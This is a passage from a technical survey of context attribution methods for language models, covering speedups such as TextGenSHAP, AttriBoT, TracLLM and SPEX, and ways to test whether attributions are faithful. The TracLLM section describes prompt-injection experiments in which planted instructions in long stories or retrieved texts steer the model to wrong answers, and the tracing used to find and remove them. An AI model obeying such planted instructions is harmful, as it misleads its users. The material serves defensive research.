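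The other two savings come from how the model reads the prompt. FlashAttention computes attention without storing the full table of token pairs, so memory grows in proportion to the length of the input instead of its square. With it, Enouen and colleagues fit as many as 20,000 tokens on one GPU. They used a block-sparse version, which skips blocks of token pairs that the model doesn't use. This suits Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), which encodes each passage separately before a decoder reads them all. Since no passage affects another's encoding, TextGenSHAP can encode every passage once and hide the removed ones from the decoder.

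The December 2023 version gives these times for one answer with 100 orders on a single A100 GPU. The prompts for the first two models contained ten documents.

| Method | T5-XXL, tokens | T5-large, tokens | T5-FiD, documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before these speedups | 20.3 hours | 12.3 hours | 5.25 minutes |
| With the hierarchy | 1.96 hours | 49 minutes | – |
| With the answer tree | 1.10 hours | 10 minutes | 1.41 minutes |
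| With reused encodings | – | – | 8.5 seconds |

Enouen and colleagues report the same orders of magnitude in the abstract of their 2024 ACL Findings paper: token-level explanations take minutes instead of hours, and document-level explanations take seconds.

Most of the token-level saving comes from the hierarchy, which is 10 times as fast as plain sampling on T5-XXL and 15 times as fast on T5-large. The answer tree adds a further factor of 1.8 on T5-XXL and 4.9 on T5-large. These figures are for the most favourable settings, with a threshold of 30% at both levels. At 10%, the method examines more of the text in detail and takes 4.19 hours on T5-XXL. For T5-FiD, reusing the encodings while decoding one mask at a time takes 2.75 minutes, slower than the answer tree. The big gain comes from decoding 100 masks together, which the smaller memory requirement makes possible.

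Using fewer orders is a simpler way to reduce the running time. With ten orders instead of 100, TextGenSHAP takes about five minutes on T5-XXL, and plain sampling takes about two hours.

### Reranking search results with the scores

Enouen and colleagues also used the document scores to reorder search results. They measured recall, the share of relevant material found, among the top-ranked documents as the list grew to 50 documents. They then computed the area under this curve, where higher is better.

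| Ranking | Natural Questions | MIRACL, original labels | MIRACL, extended labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine alone | 84.23 | 80.18 | 84.53 |
| TextGenSHAP | 88.53 | 77.33 | 86.43 |
| Banzhaf, 50% kept | 88.56 | 78.19 | 86.17 |
| Banzhaf, 10% kept | 88.74 | 82.38 | 86.53 |
| Attention | 88.35 | 78.27 | 84.30 |

On Natural Questions, a set of search questions with answers in Wikipedia, TextGenSHAP improved the passage ranking by 4.3 points, but the model's attention weights improved it nearly as much without any masking. On MIRACL's original labels, TextGenSHAP made the ranking worse. Enouen and colleagues blame the labels, which cover only ten passages per question out of millions. They added labels by having T5-XXL answer each question from the passages already labelled relevant, then counting any passage that contained one of those answers as relevant. With the added labels, TextGenSHAP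 ranked passages better than the search engine. But these labels come from a T5 model, so they may favour passages that T5 models can use easily.

Missing labels also can't be the whole explanation, because the Banzhaf variant that keeps 10% of the documents improved the ranking on the original labels. When masks keep so few documents, each remaining document is often alone or nearly alone with the question. MIRACL's annotators similarly judged whether each passage was enough to answer the question. A good passage gets a lower Shapley value if other passages contain the same information, which is sensible for dividing credit but not for ranking search results.

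In a further test, the model answered again with a smaller set of documents, selected using the scores. On Natural Questions, this slightly raised the area under its accuracy curve, from 50.5 to 52.7.

### Which speedups work on current models

Most current language models are decoder-only, meaning that one network reads the prompt and writes the answer. Neither the hierarchy nor FlashAttention needs a separate encoder, and the hierarchy works even with text-only access. The answer tree works if the user runs the model's code, but it saves time only when short answers recur. A 200-token summary or a long chain of reasoning will rarely come out the same twice. If the target is the log probability of a fixed answer, the tree is unnecessary because the model generates nothing.

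When documents are removed from a decoder-only model's input, only the encoding of the text before the first removal can be reused. Each token's internal vectors depend on all the tokens before it, so removing the third document changes the vectors of every later document.

### Refinement and neighbourhoods in MExGen

Monteiro Paes and colleagues call their framework MExGen. It uses the same coarse-to-fine idea as TextGenSHAP but works with several attribution methods. After each round it rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1:

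ψ = 2 × (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score) − 1

The method then splits a unit if its rescaled score ψ reaches a threshold and is among the k highest. Suppose five documents score 6, 5, 1, 0 and −1. Their rescaled scores are 1, 0.71, −0.43, −0.71 and −1, so a threshold of 0 with k = 3 splits the first two documents. The other three stay in the prompt as single units.

Because the rescaling is relative, the highest-scoring document always gets a 1, and MExGen splits it into smaller units even if all the scores are noise. The lowest always gets a −1, so MExGen usually doesn't split text that counts against the answer. Users can also choose which units to split, and it is often worth splitting a strongly negative document by hand.

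MExGen can use L-SHAP (Local Shapley) at each level. L-SHAP assumes that a unit interacts mainly with nearby text. To score a sentence, it computes a Shapley value within a small window around the sentence and leaves the rest of the prompt in place. With one neighbour on each side, a window has eight masks, and neighbouring windows share many of them. A 40-sentence article takes 156 queries, and the number grows in proportion to the length. MExGen also limits how many units one mask removes. With a limit of two, the same article takes 118 queries.

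The assumption fails when related sentences are far apart. Suppose the article contains A and B but not C. If A and B are adjacent, L-SHAP without the extra limit gives each a score of 3, their ordinary Shapley value. If five sentences separate them, no window contains both, and each scores zero. So L-SHAP is better suited to phrases within a sentence than to facts scattered over a long report. In MExGen's tests on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, L-SHAP performed about as well as C-LIME.

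### AttriBoT: cheaper leave-one-out scores

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, keep the plain leave-one-out score and reduce the cost of computing it. They combine several techniques.

**Caching** avoids recomputing the text before a removal, which doesn't change. At each attention layer, the model computes a key and a value vector for every token, and a program can store these for reuse. If sentence 150 of 200 is missing, the model can reuse the vectors for the first 149 sentences. Averaged over all the sentences, this halves the computation, but the measured speedup was about 1.6 times. The scores stay the same apart from rounding errors. Random masks benefit much less. If each sentence has a 50% chance of removal, the first gap comes after one sentence on average, so there is almost nothing to reuse.

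**Hierarchical scoring** works as before, except that AttriBoT deletes the unopened groups from the prompt. In the example of ten documents with 20 sentences each, keeping two documents cuts the number of queries from 200 to 50. Computation falls further, by a factor of 12, because the later prompts have only 39 sentences. However, each sentence's score now reflects its effect when the other eight documents are absent. For Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine several Wikipedia articles, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. This suggests that a low-scoring paragraph rarely contains an important sentence, at least in texts with little repetition.

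**Proxy models** are smaller models that stand in for the one under study. The large model writes the answer, and the proxy computes how the probability of that answer changes when each sentence is removed from the document. On HotpotQA, the scores from Llama 70B had a correlation of 0.94 with those from Llama 8B and 0.88 with those from the smallest model, Llama 1B. A proxy can also just select sentences for the large model to rescore. The ten sentences that Llama 8B ranked highest included 85% of the sentences with exceptionally high scores under Llama 70B.

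Together, these techniques were more than 300 times as fast as exact leave-one-out and matched its results more closely than earlier methods did. Computing the scores could take a thirtieth of the time it took to generate the answer. The longest inputs were scientific papers that averaged 4,116 tokens. Liu and colleagues excluded papers with 60 or more paragraphs, partly because exact leave-one-out, their standard for comparison, would have taken too long. They therefore didn't test the approximations on the longer documents for which faster methods are most useful.

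For a closed model, the proxy has to come from another family. When Liu and colleagues used a Mistral model as the proxy for Llama 70B, the results were somewhat worse but still useful. It is harder to know how well this works for a closed model from 2026, which may be much more capable than any open proxy.

AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, so it too can give a low score to a passage whose content is repeated elsewhere in the input. Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicates from the input first. That works when a search engine returns the same passage twice, but A and B state the same fact in different words, so a program that looks for identical text would keep both.

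### TracLLM: searching for the few texts that matter

Often the user needs only the few passages responsible for an answer, not a score for every passage. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, find them with a search that resembles a knockout tournament. The user chooses K, the number of texts to find, and the program works as follows:

1. It halves the context repeatedly until there are more than K groups.
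2. It scores each group, for example with Shapley values.
3. It keeps the K highest-scoring groups and discards the rest.
4. It halves each remaining group and returns to step 2, until every group is a single text.

With 200 passages and K = 5, the search starts with eight groups of 25. Five more rounds, each with at most ten groups, narrow these to single passages, so the program scores at most 58 groups. With 20 orders per round, that takes about 1,160 queries, while scoring all 200 passages separately would take 4,000. The prompts also get shorter each round.

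TracLLM also changes the Shapley value by averaging only the largest 20% of a group's contributions. Wang and colleagues explain why with two sentences, "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie". Whichever comes second completes the argument that Alice is taller than Charlie, while the first contributes little, so an ordinary average dilutes the effect. The change makes important text easier to find, but the scores can no longer be read as ordinary Shapley values. In the Nobel example, the largest of the six contributions is 8 for A, 8 for B and 0 for C, so the scores add up to 16 instead of 6 and C looks harmless. Picking the largest contributions also favours groups with noisy estimates. Finally, TracLLM runs the search with three scoring methods (Shapley, leave-one-out and each group alone) and gives each text the highest of its scores.

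Wang and colleagues prove that the search succeeds when the answer appears only if all the texts in some set are present, and also when any one text in the set is enough. The proof assumes exact Shapley values and a K at least as large as the set. Real runs estimate these values from a few random orders, and real answers can mix the two cases, so the proof gives a reason to expect good results but doesn't guarantee them.

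They tested the method mainly on attacks, where the responsible text is known. In one test they took stories from the NarrativeQA dataset, averaging 18,409 words, and inserted in five places an instruction to give a wrong answer. They divided each story into 100-word passages and had every method pick five passages. Precision is the share of these that contained part of the instruction. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, run on a server with four A100 GPUs.

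| Method | Precision | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.05 | 11 |
| The model's own citations | 0.25 | 3 |
| Each passage alone | 0.95 | 5 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.21 | 464 |
| Shapley, 5 orders | 0.71 | 1,043 |
| Shapley, 20 orders | 0.93 | 4,280 |
| ContextCite, 500 masks | 0.78 | 648 |
| TracLLM | 0.96 | 645 |

TracLLM performs as well as Shapley sampling with 20 orders in about a seventh of the time. Leave-one-out does badly because removing one copy of the instruction leaves four others. Surprisingly, giving the model each passage alone works as well as TracLLM and takes five seconds. Each copy was enough by itself to produce the wrong answer, so this test didn't need a search.

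The difference appears when an output depends on several passages together. In another experiment, one planted text stated that Bob's favourite phrase was "No idea", and another contained an instruction to reply with Bob's favourite phrase. With GPT-4o-mini, TracLLM found 95% of the planted texts, whereas testing each passage alone found 14%. Testing each passage alone is still a sensible first step because it takes so little time, and a search can follow if no single passage reproduces the answer.

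Wang and colleagues used their longest contexts, synthetic ones of 40,000 words, only to measure speed. Shapley sampling with 20 orderings took 18 times as long as TracLLM on these contexts.

The search also helps repair an answer. With three planted instructions, the attack on the NarrativeQA stories succeeded 96% of the time, and removing the five texts that TracLLM selected lowered this to 2%. If an attacker plants more than K texts, the user can remove the K texts the search finds and repeat it until the answer changes. With ten planted instructions, this took about two runs on average.

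### SPEX and ProxySPEX: scores for combinations

The methods so far give each unit one score, which can't show that two sentences repeat each other or work only together. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses a surrogate that also has terms for groups of units. In the paper's example, the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score each word separately have to credit "never" and "fails" individually for the positive sentiment, while SPEX can credit the pair.

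The terms are Fourier coefficients. For a group T, the coefficient is

F(T) = ½ × (average of v when an even number of units in T are present − average of v when an odd number are)

For a single unit this is minus half the Banzhaf value, so A's coefficient in the Nobel example is −1.875. For the pair A and B, the average is −4.75 when both or neither are present and −1.5 when exactly one is, so the coefficient is −1.625. Adding this term to the linear surrogate raises the share of variance it explains from 72% to 97%.

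Testing every group is impossible in a long prompt, since 100 sentences form 75 million groups of five. SPEX relies on nearly all the coefficients being close to zero. It chooses its masks so that the coefficients add up in batches, few of which contain more than one large coefficient. It then shifts the masks in a fixed pattern. Each shift either flips the sign of the large coefficient or leaves it unchanged, depending on which units are in that coefficient's group. The sequence of flips identifies the group, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy signal.

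SPEX can handle about 1,000 units. In tests with a small review classifier and Llama-3.2-3B, it predicted the output for new random masks up to 20% better than methods that score units separately. On one HotpotQA question with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was among the three sentences that people marked as necessary.

The drawback is the number of queries, about 20,000 for 100 units. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce this by a factor of about ten in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that large interactions are seldom isolated. If a group of three units has a large coefficient, for example, the pairs within it usually do too. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, learn this kind of pattern well. ProxySPEX queries the model on random masks, fits the trees to the results, and extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200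 coefficients are usually enough.

Butler and colleagues tested inputs of up to 512 words or 128 sentences, with small Llama models for the question-answering tasks. They used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n masks for n units. For the 200 sentences in the ten documents, that would be 3,100 to 12,200 queries. ProxySPEX predicted the model's output about 15% to 25% better than a lasso fitted to the same masks. The lasso also stopped improving as the number of masks grew, because a linear formula can't represent interactions however much data it is fitted to.

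A user who only wants the most important sentences can start by fitting a lasso surrogate to a few dozen masked versions of the document, as in ContextCite. ProxySPEX makes sense when the surrogate predicts held-out masks poorly and the user needs to know why. The SPEX and ProxySPEX papers both describe removing text by replacing it with a mask token, which may be an unnatural input for a text generator such as Llama.

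### Paying once for many prompts

A user who has to explain thousands of answers from the same closed model can pay most of the cost in advance. This is the purpose of the trained surrogate by Rezaee and colleagues. Their scoring model assigns an energy E to a set of prompt sentences and a response sentence, with low energy for combinations that belong together. They then train a second network to choose sentences by minimising

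E(chosen sentences, response sentence) − E(other sentences, response sentence) + λ × (number of sentences chosen)

In practice, the last term uses continuous weights between 0 and 1 instead of a count. A sentence is worth choosing if it fits the response and if leaving it out would make the other sentences fit better than they should.

Training the surrogate takes 20,000 queries to the closed model, and explaining a prompt afterwards takes none. Rezaee and colleagues calculate that the surrogate saves queries overall after 20 prompts, but they compare it with a version of LIME that uses 1,000 queries per prompt. Their prompts average only about 15 sentences, for which C-LIME would need at most about 150 queries. The surrogate saves queries after 133 prompts when compared with C-LIME at 150 queries per prompt, and after 625 when compared with ContextCite at 32 masks per prompt. These prompts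 are also short, and the paper leaves long, complex contexts to future work.

The results are mixed. Rezaee and colleagues tested the methods on biographies that Llama 3.1 8B wrote from lists of facts. They measured how well a sentence was preserved when the prompt kept only the chosen facts, then subtracted how well it was preserved without them. When they measured this with a natural language inference model, the surrogate scored 0.11 and LIME 0.13. When they used the sentence's log probability, the surrogate scored 0.12, LIME 0.42, and simple string matching 0.73. String matching does well here because the biographies repeat the facts almost word for word, but it is still a baseline worth checking before training a surrogate.

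### Gradients and attention on long inputs

Gradient attribution can score every token in a long document with one backward pass, but its precision in the NarrativeQA test was only 0.05. Picking passages at random would give about 0.03, since the planted instructions touched about six of some 184 passages. Wang and colleagues suspect that the gradients of individual tokens become noisy in long contexts. They scored each passage by summing the absolute values of its gradients, so the noise from a hundred words accumulates instead of cancelling out.

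Length is unlikely to be the only cause. In another test, the context consisted of 50 retrieved texts, up to five of them malicious, so choosing at random would give a precision of at most 0.10. Plain gradient saliency reached 0.11 and 0.13 on two datasets and 0.33 on the third. Wang and colleagues didn't test AttnLRP or any other version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which did much better than saliency on short texts.

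Attention weights are a more promising shortcut. They nearly matched Shapley values for reranking on Natural Questions, and Liu and colleagues found them surprisingly close to leave-one-out on Qwen 2.5 72B, though less so on Llama 70B. *AttnTrace* (2025) builds a tracing method on attention weights and reports significantly better results than earlier methods. Attention weights can be high for text that has no effect on the answer, so it makes sense to use them to choose which passages to inspect, then remove those passages and see whether the answer changes.

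## Testing whether an attribution is faithful

Removing high-scoring text and querying the model again is also the basis of most faithfulness tests.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two tests of this kind along with RISE. The deletion test removes the units one at a time, highest score first, and records the target score after each removal. A good ranking makes the target score drop early, so the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the units in the same order. A good ranking then makes the target score rise early, so the area is large.

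Leave-one-out, Banzhaf and Shapley values all tie A and B for first and rank C last in the Nobel example. The table compares the order A, B, C with one that wrongly starts with C. Each number shows how far the log probability falls from −1, its value for the full prompt.

| Order of deletion | One removed | Two removed | All removed | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 9 | 6 | 5.33 |
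| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

In the last step of the first row, the fall shrinks from 9 to 6 because deleting C, the only sentence left, raises the log probability of the right answer from −10 to −7. A curve that recovers near its end is a sign that the last units deleted were making the answer less likely.

The average fall is the usual summary of such a curve. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, define this area over the perturbation curve as

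AOPC = (1/d) × Σ [v(all units) − v(all units except the top k)]

where k runs from 1 to d, the number of units. It depends only on the order of the scores. Leave-one-out gives A a score of 1 and Shapley values give it 3.67, but both methods get the maximum of 5.33.

Inserting A, B and C in that order produces a rise of 6 at the first step and no change after that. Inserting C first produces a fall of 3 before any rise.

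The results of these tests also depend on what replaces the removed parts. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that a classifier could label an oval patch of an image on a plain canvas as a balloon, so they started the insertion test from a blurred image. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Text can't be blurred, so the tester must choose among the removal rules described earlier.

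For generated text, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* deletes whole sentences and tracks the probability of the original output. Huang and Chan removed 5% of the tokens at a time from classification prompts and recorded how often the predicted class flipped. Counting flips is easy to understand, but it misses drops in confidence that don't change the class.

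### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two related measures come from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark by Jay DeYoung and others. They test a chosen set of top-scoring units instead of a whole ranking. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) gives the formulas, which in the notation used here are:

comprehensiveness = v(all units) − v(all units except the top ones)

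sufficiency = v(all units) − v(top units only)

High comprehensiveness is good, because removing the chosen text should make the answer less likely. Low sufficiency is good, because the chosen text should support the answer by itself. The benchmark computes each score for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averages the five results.

| Chosen sentences | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
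|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| A, B | 9 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 9 |

Sentence A alone has perfect sufficiency but low comprehensiveness, since B still contains the answer when A is gone. A tester who measured only sufficiency would not learn that the prompt contained a second source.

Both measures also work with text-only access. Rezaee and colleagues scored regenerated biographies by entailment, averaging over three random seeds. Comprehensiveness was limited for every method they tested, because the model could write a plausible biography from memory without the relevant facts in the prompt. A low comprehensiveness score can therefore mean that the model didn't need the prompt, even if the attribution ranked the sentences correctly.

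### Comparing results across models

Edin and colleagues show that a perfect attribution can score differently on different models. Suppose one model adds up four inputs with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another uses 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The correct attributions are the weights. If the inputs are deleted one at a time, largest weight first, the average fall in output is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, which relies on fewer inputs. In their experiments, the highest score that any deletion order could reach averaged 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another on the same dataset. They found eleven studies at leading conferences that compare such scores across models, and warn that the conclusions may be wrong.

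Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest values that any order can reach and rescale:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The limits in the Nobel example are 2 and 5.33. A random order averages 3.22, which rescales to 0.37. Trying every order is impossible for long inputs, so Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which extends only the few most promising orders at each step. For 40 sentences and a beam of five, finding both limits takes about 8,000 queries. They needed a beam of 1,000 for one of their datasets.

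This correction is unnecessary for comparing methods on a single prompt and model, because it can't change which method ranks first. For that comparison, the result for random orders is a reference point that takes less computation.

### Testing the size of the scores

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes infidelity, a measure by Chih-Kuan Yeh and others that tests the sizes of the scores as well as their order. For each removal, one adds up the scores of the removed units and compares the sum with the actual fall in the target score. Infidelity is the mean squared difference between the two, so lower is better. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* uses it alongside the deletion test.

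The result depends on which removals one tries:

| Removals tested | Leave-one-out | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each Nobel sentence alone | 0 | 5.56 | 5.33 |
| All seven possible removals | 9.57 | 4.50 | 4.24 |

Leave-one-out has no error on single removals because its scores are computed from them. It does worst on the full set, mainly because it predicts a fall of 2 when A and B are both removed, and the actual fall is 9. Testers who report infidelity should therefore say which removals they used, and should choose removals that resemble the intended use, such as deleting one page from a set of search results.

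### Soft tests

Deleting the highest-scoring half of a prompt's tokens is a drastic change, and the cut-off is arbitrary. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) introduced softer versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that use each token's score, which must lie between 0 and 1, as a probability. A token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being kept when measuring sufficiency and an 80% chance of being removed when measuring comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan zero a removed token's whole embedding, whereas Zhao and Shan decide at random for each number in the embedding whether to zero it, so a token can be partly present.

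Zhao and Shan adapted the tests to text generation. They found the probability of one particular next token too sensitive, since almost any disturbance took most of it away. They instead compare the probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary, p before masking and p′ after, using the Hellinger distance:

H = √( ½ × Σ (√p − √p′)² )

This is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. They compute it at every fifth token of the output to save time. Write H₀ for the distance after zeroing the entire input. The two measures, both better when higher, are

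soft sufficiency = max(0, H₀ − H after keeping by score) / H₀

soft comprehensiveness = H after removing by score / H₀

In 2026 Huang and Chan found a serious flaw in these measures. Suppose one method scores sentences A, B and C at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and another scores them at 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The proportions are the same, but each score is used as the probability of keeping that sentence, so the first method keeps 2.1 sentences on average and the second keeps 0.7. If A and B are the correct sentences, at least one of them is kept 99% of the time with the first method and 51% with the second, so the first looks far more sufficient only because its scores are larger.

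On IMDb film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept about 80 words on average, while four gradient-based methods kept 18 to 21. The random scores also beat all four on soft sufficiency. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for testing explanations of text classifiers, uses soft tests because its developers consider them more accurate than complete removal. Users of such a toolkit should check how much text each method keeps before comparing results.

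Huang and Chan's repair raises every score s to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share π of the m tokens:

(1/m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π

A power above 1 lowers the scores and a power below 1 raises them, without changing their order. A program finds the power α by trial and error. For π = 0.5, the powers for the two Nobel lists are about 2.9 and 0.46, and the probabilities become 0.74, 0.74 and 0.03 for the first method and 0.58, 0.58 and 0.35 for the second. Both methods now keep 1.5 sentences on average, but the first keeps at least one correct sentence 93% of the time and the second 82%, although the original lists differed only by a factor of three. The repaired test therefore still depends on how a method scales its scores. Dividing each list by its maximum before applying the power, and multiplying the result by 0.9 to keep it below 1, would remove this difference.

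Huang and Chan repeat the test for 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random masks each, and report the area under the resulting curve. Soft comprehensiveness can exceed 1 because partly masked text sometimes disturbs the output more than an empty input does, just as C alone was worse than no sentences. With Llama-3.1-8B, every method's area was above 1.5 on the yes/no questions of BoolQ and below 0.9 on the other four datasets, so an average over all five depends heavily on BoolQ.

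The tester also has to choose whether to recompute the model's attention for the masked input or reuse the attention weights from the original prompt. Recomputing is closer to what would happen if a user removed the text, because the model can draw on other text for its answer. With the weights fixed, the model could not pay more attention to B to make up for the loss of A. The result then shows mainly what the masked tokens' content contributed under the original weights, which is useful for studying how the model produced the original answer.

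### Tests by removal favour methods that work by removal

A method that scores text by removing it has an advantage in a test that also removes text. Huang and Chan note that a method that zeroes one token at a time (leave-one-out) should in theory be the upper bound on a deletion test that measures the change in probability. This is true if the effect of removing several tokens equals the sum of the effects of removing each one, but not when text repeats. Still, a high score on a deletion test is weaker evidence of faithfulness for leave-one-out than for a gradient-based method.

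Both the method and the test may also rely on the unnatural inputs described earlier. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) rules out such inputs in its definition of faithfulness. The scores must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated tolerance, and the changes must be valid, which for masking means that the model saw masked text in training. The paper argues that perturbation-based methods fail on validity, and that gradient-based methods fail on prediction because they measure the effect of tiny changes. The validity objection is fair for mask tokens and zeroed embeddings, but it seems too harsh for sentence deletion, which often leaves an ordinary prompt.

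Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, raise further objections to removal tests on large language models. The model may answer from memory, refuse to respond to a strange prompt, or change its answer because a comma is missing. They focus on explanations that models write themselves, but the same problems affect input attributions. Refusals are the most troubling because they lower the probability of the original answer, so text can look essential only because removing it triggers a refusal.

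Retraining is one way to avoid testing a model on inputs unlike its training data. Sara Hooker and others proposed removing the top-scoring parts from the training data, training a new model on what is left, and comparing its accuracy with that of a model trained with random parts removed. The new model has learned to handle the gaps, but the test needs a new model for every attribution method and cut-off.

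### Text whose influence is known

A tester can insert text into the prompt and check whether the attribution method scores it correctly. Zhao and Shan used prompts in which one word suggests the answer, such as "Tennessee" for "Nashville", and inserted an unrelated sentence about a phone call. Like Vitale and colleagues, they kept only the prompts where the insertion did not change the output. They checked how often a method's top tokens included the suggestive word, and how often they included nothing from the inserted sentence.

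The first half of this test is less secure than the second because it assumes, without confirmation, that the model's output depends on "Tennessee". The word could matter less to the output than people expect.

Planting text that determines the answer is a better test of high scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends a protocol by Jasmijn Bastings and others for text classifiers. They add an artificial shortcut to the training data, such as a word that always appears with one label, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether the attribution ranks that word near the top. Without retraining, one can invent a prize and put a sentence naming its winner in the prompt. The model can't have learned the winner in training, so the sentence should score high if the model outputs the winner's name. Adding the same fact in different words then tests whether the method handles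 repetition.

An attribution method that finds planted text may still miss subtler evidence. An attacker's instruction or an invented prize may stand out more than the decisive clause of a contract does.

Comparing an attribution with passages that people have marked as evidence does not test whether it is faithful, because the model may rely on something else. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly from the road. Comparing the attribution with a box drawn around the car would count the road as an error, although the classifier used it.

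### Tests with another removal rule

In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) replace the words an attribution ranks as important instead of removing them. They mask the top 10% of tokens, and a second language model fills the gaps with text meant to change the classifier's prediction. If the prediction stays the same, they mask another 10%, up to half the text. The best attribution is the one that changes the prediction with the fewest replaced tokens.

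They also used Gemma-2B, a small 2024 model, to measure how unnatural the altered text was. They counted a text as unnatural if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. The ranges below cover three attribution methods, on sentences from film reviews.

| How the tokens changed | Classifier fine-tuned on the task | General instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
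| Rewritten by a language model | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| Deleted | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Hidden from attention | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Replaced with a mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to this kind of damage, so the low figures for the fine-tuned classifier don't mean that its altered inputs read well. The general version is closer to what most people use, and its deletion figures vary widely between methods. Deleting the words chosen by a gradient-based method produced unnatural text 20% of the time, compared with 81% for KernelSHAP. A deletion test can therefore compare methods under quite different conditions.

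On the general version, the methods ranked similarly whichever language model did the rewriting, but their rankings under deletion, mask tokens and blocked attention agreed poorly. This supports Basu and Chakraborty's advice to report results under more than one removal rule. A weakness of rewriting is that the second model's edits may change the prediction without touching the original reason for it. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested only classification, where there is a clear alternative label to aim for.

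### Randomized weights

Julius Adebayo and others proposed another check, which keeps the input the same but replaces the model's trained weights with random ones and computes the attribution again. If the scores barely change, they can't be explaining anything the model learned. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method for images that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed this check because its maps looked much the same for a trained network and a random one.

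*Playing the network backward* (2026) applies the check to image classifiers in stages, randomizing the layers cumulatively from the output towards the input. At each stage it computes the rank correlation between the old and new scores, ignoring their signs. An attribution method fails if the correlation stays close to 1. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomizes only the last three layers of its network, and treats the check as a supplement because later researchers found shortcomings in randomizing from the output towards the input.

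Adebayo's second check trains a model on shuffled labels, which is impractical for large language models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* stresses that passing both checks is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and it lists no published results on either check for LIME, KernelSHAP or RISE. These methods would probably pass the weight check almost automatically, since they compute their scores from the model's outputs, which random weights change completely. The check is more informative for a method that could ignore the model, such as matching strings between prompt and answer, which gives the same scores whatever the weights are.

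### Repeatability

A method based on random masks should give similar scores when rerun with new masks. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) tested this by computing the standard deviation of each token's score over ten runs of 64 altered prompts each. The standard deviation was only 0.0046 for GPT-3.5 and higher for Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 2.1. These are old models and the result comes from one prompt, "What is the meaning of life?", but the procedure works for any model.

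The spread across runs shows which differences between scores are safe to interpret. With 32 random masks and a regression, the standard error of A's score in the Nobel example was about 0.6, so a single run could easily score A a full point above B even though the two are equal. A low spread doesn't prove that the scores are accurate. Leave-one-out with a fixed answer and exact log probabilities gives identical scores every time, but it scores both A and B zero when they are the only sentences.

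*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) summarises stability in one number. It averages several lists of scores, correlates each list with the average, and takes the mean of the correlations. The paper uses this number to compare models trained with different random seeds, but the same calculation also works for repeated runs on one model. It needs a fair number of runs, because each list is part of the average, which raises its correlation with that average. Two unrelated lists would typically get a value of about 0.7, and ten would get about 0.3.

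Scores vary across new masks, new output seeds and paraphrases for different reasons, so the three spreads are best reported separately. New masks show the error from limited sampling, which more queries will reduce. New seeds show how much the model's answers vary. A paraphrase may change what the model relies on, so different scores after a paraphrase aren't necessarily an error, but they do mean that the explanation applies to one wording of the prompt.

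### A short protocol

For a single answer that matters, the following checks are affordable even with text-only access:

1. Write down the target score, units and removal rule before looking at any results.
2. Compute the scores at least three times with new masks, and report the spread for each unit.
3. Delete the top units together and compare the fall with that from deleting random units of similar length.
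4. Keep only the top units and see whether the answer survives.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a second removal rule, and read some of the altered prompts and answers.
6. Plant an invented fact that the answer needs, a reworded copy of it, and an irrelevant sentence, then check their scores.

Someone choosing a method for regular use should repeat the test on many prompts and add a second measure, such as infidelity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work by Richard Tomsett and others in which the method ranked highest on one measure was often ranked lowest on another.

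Several results should make a user distrust the scores:

- Deleting random text hurts the answer as much as deleting the top units.
- The top units change places from run to run.
- Deleting low-scoring units together changes the answer, which suggests repeated information.
- The altered prompts produce refusals or nonsense.
- The highest scores fall on punctuation or start tokens.
- The scores stay the same when the user asks about a different answer.

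## Direct comparisons of the methods, and how to choose

Each comparison of attribution methods on generated text covers a different small set of methods and uses its own test. The results are most useful for choosing between methods evaluated on the same test, with the same units and about the same number of queries.

### C-LIME, Shapley values and leave-one-out

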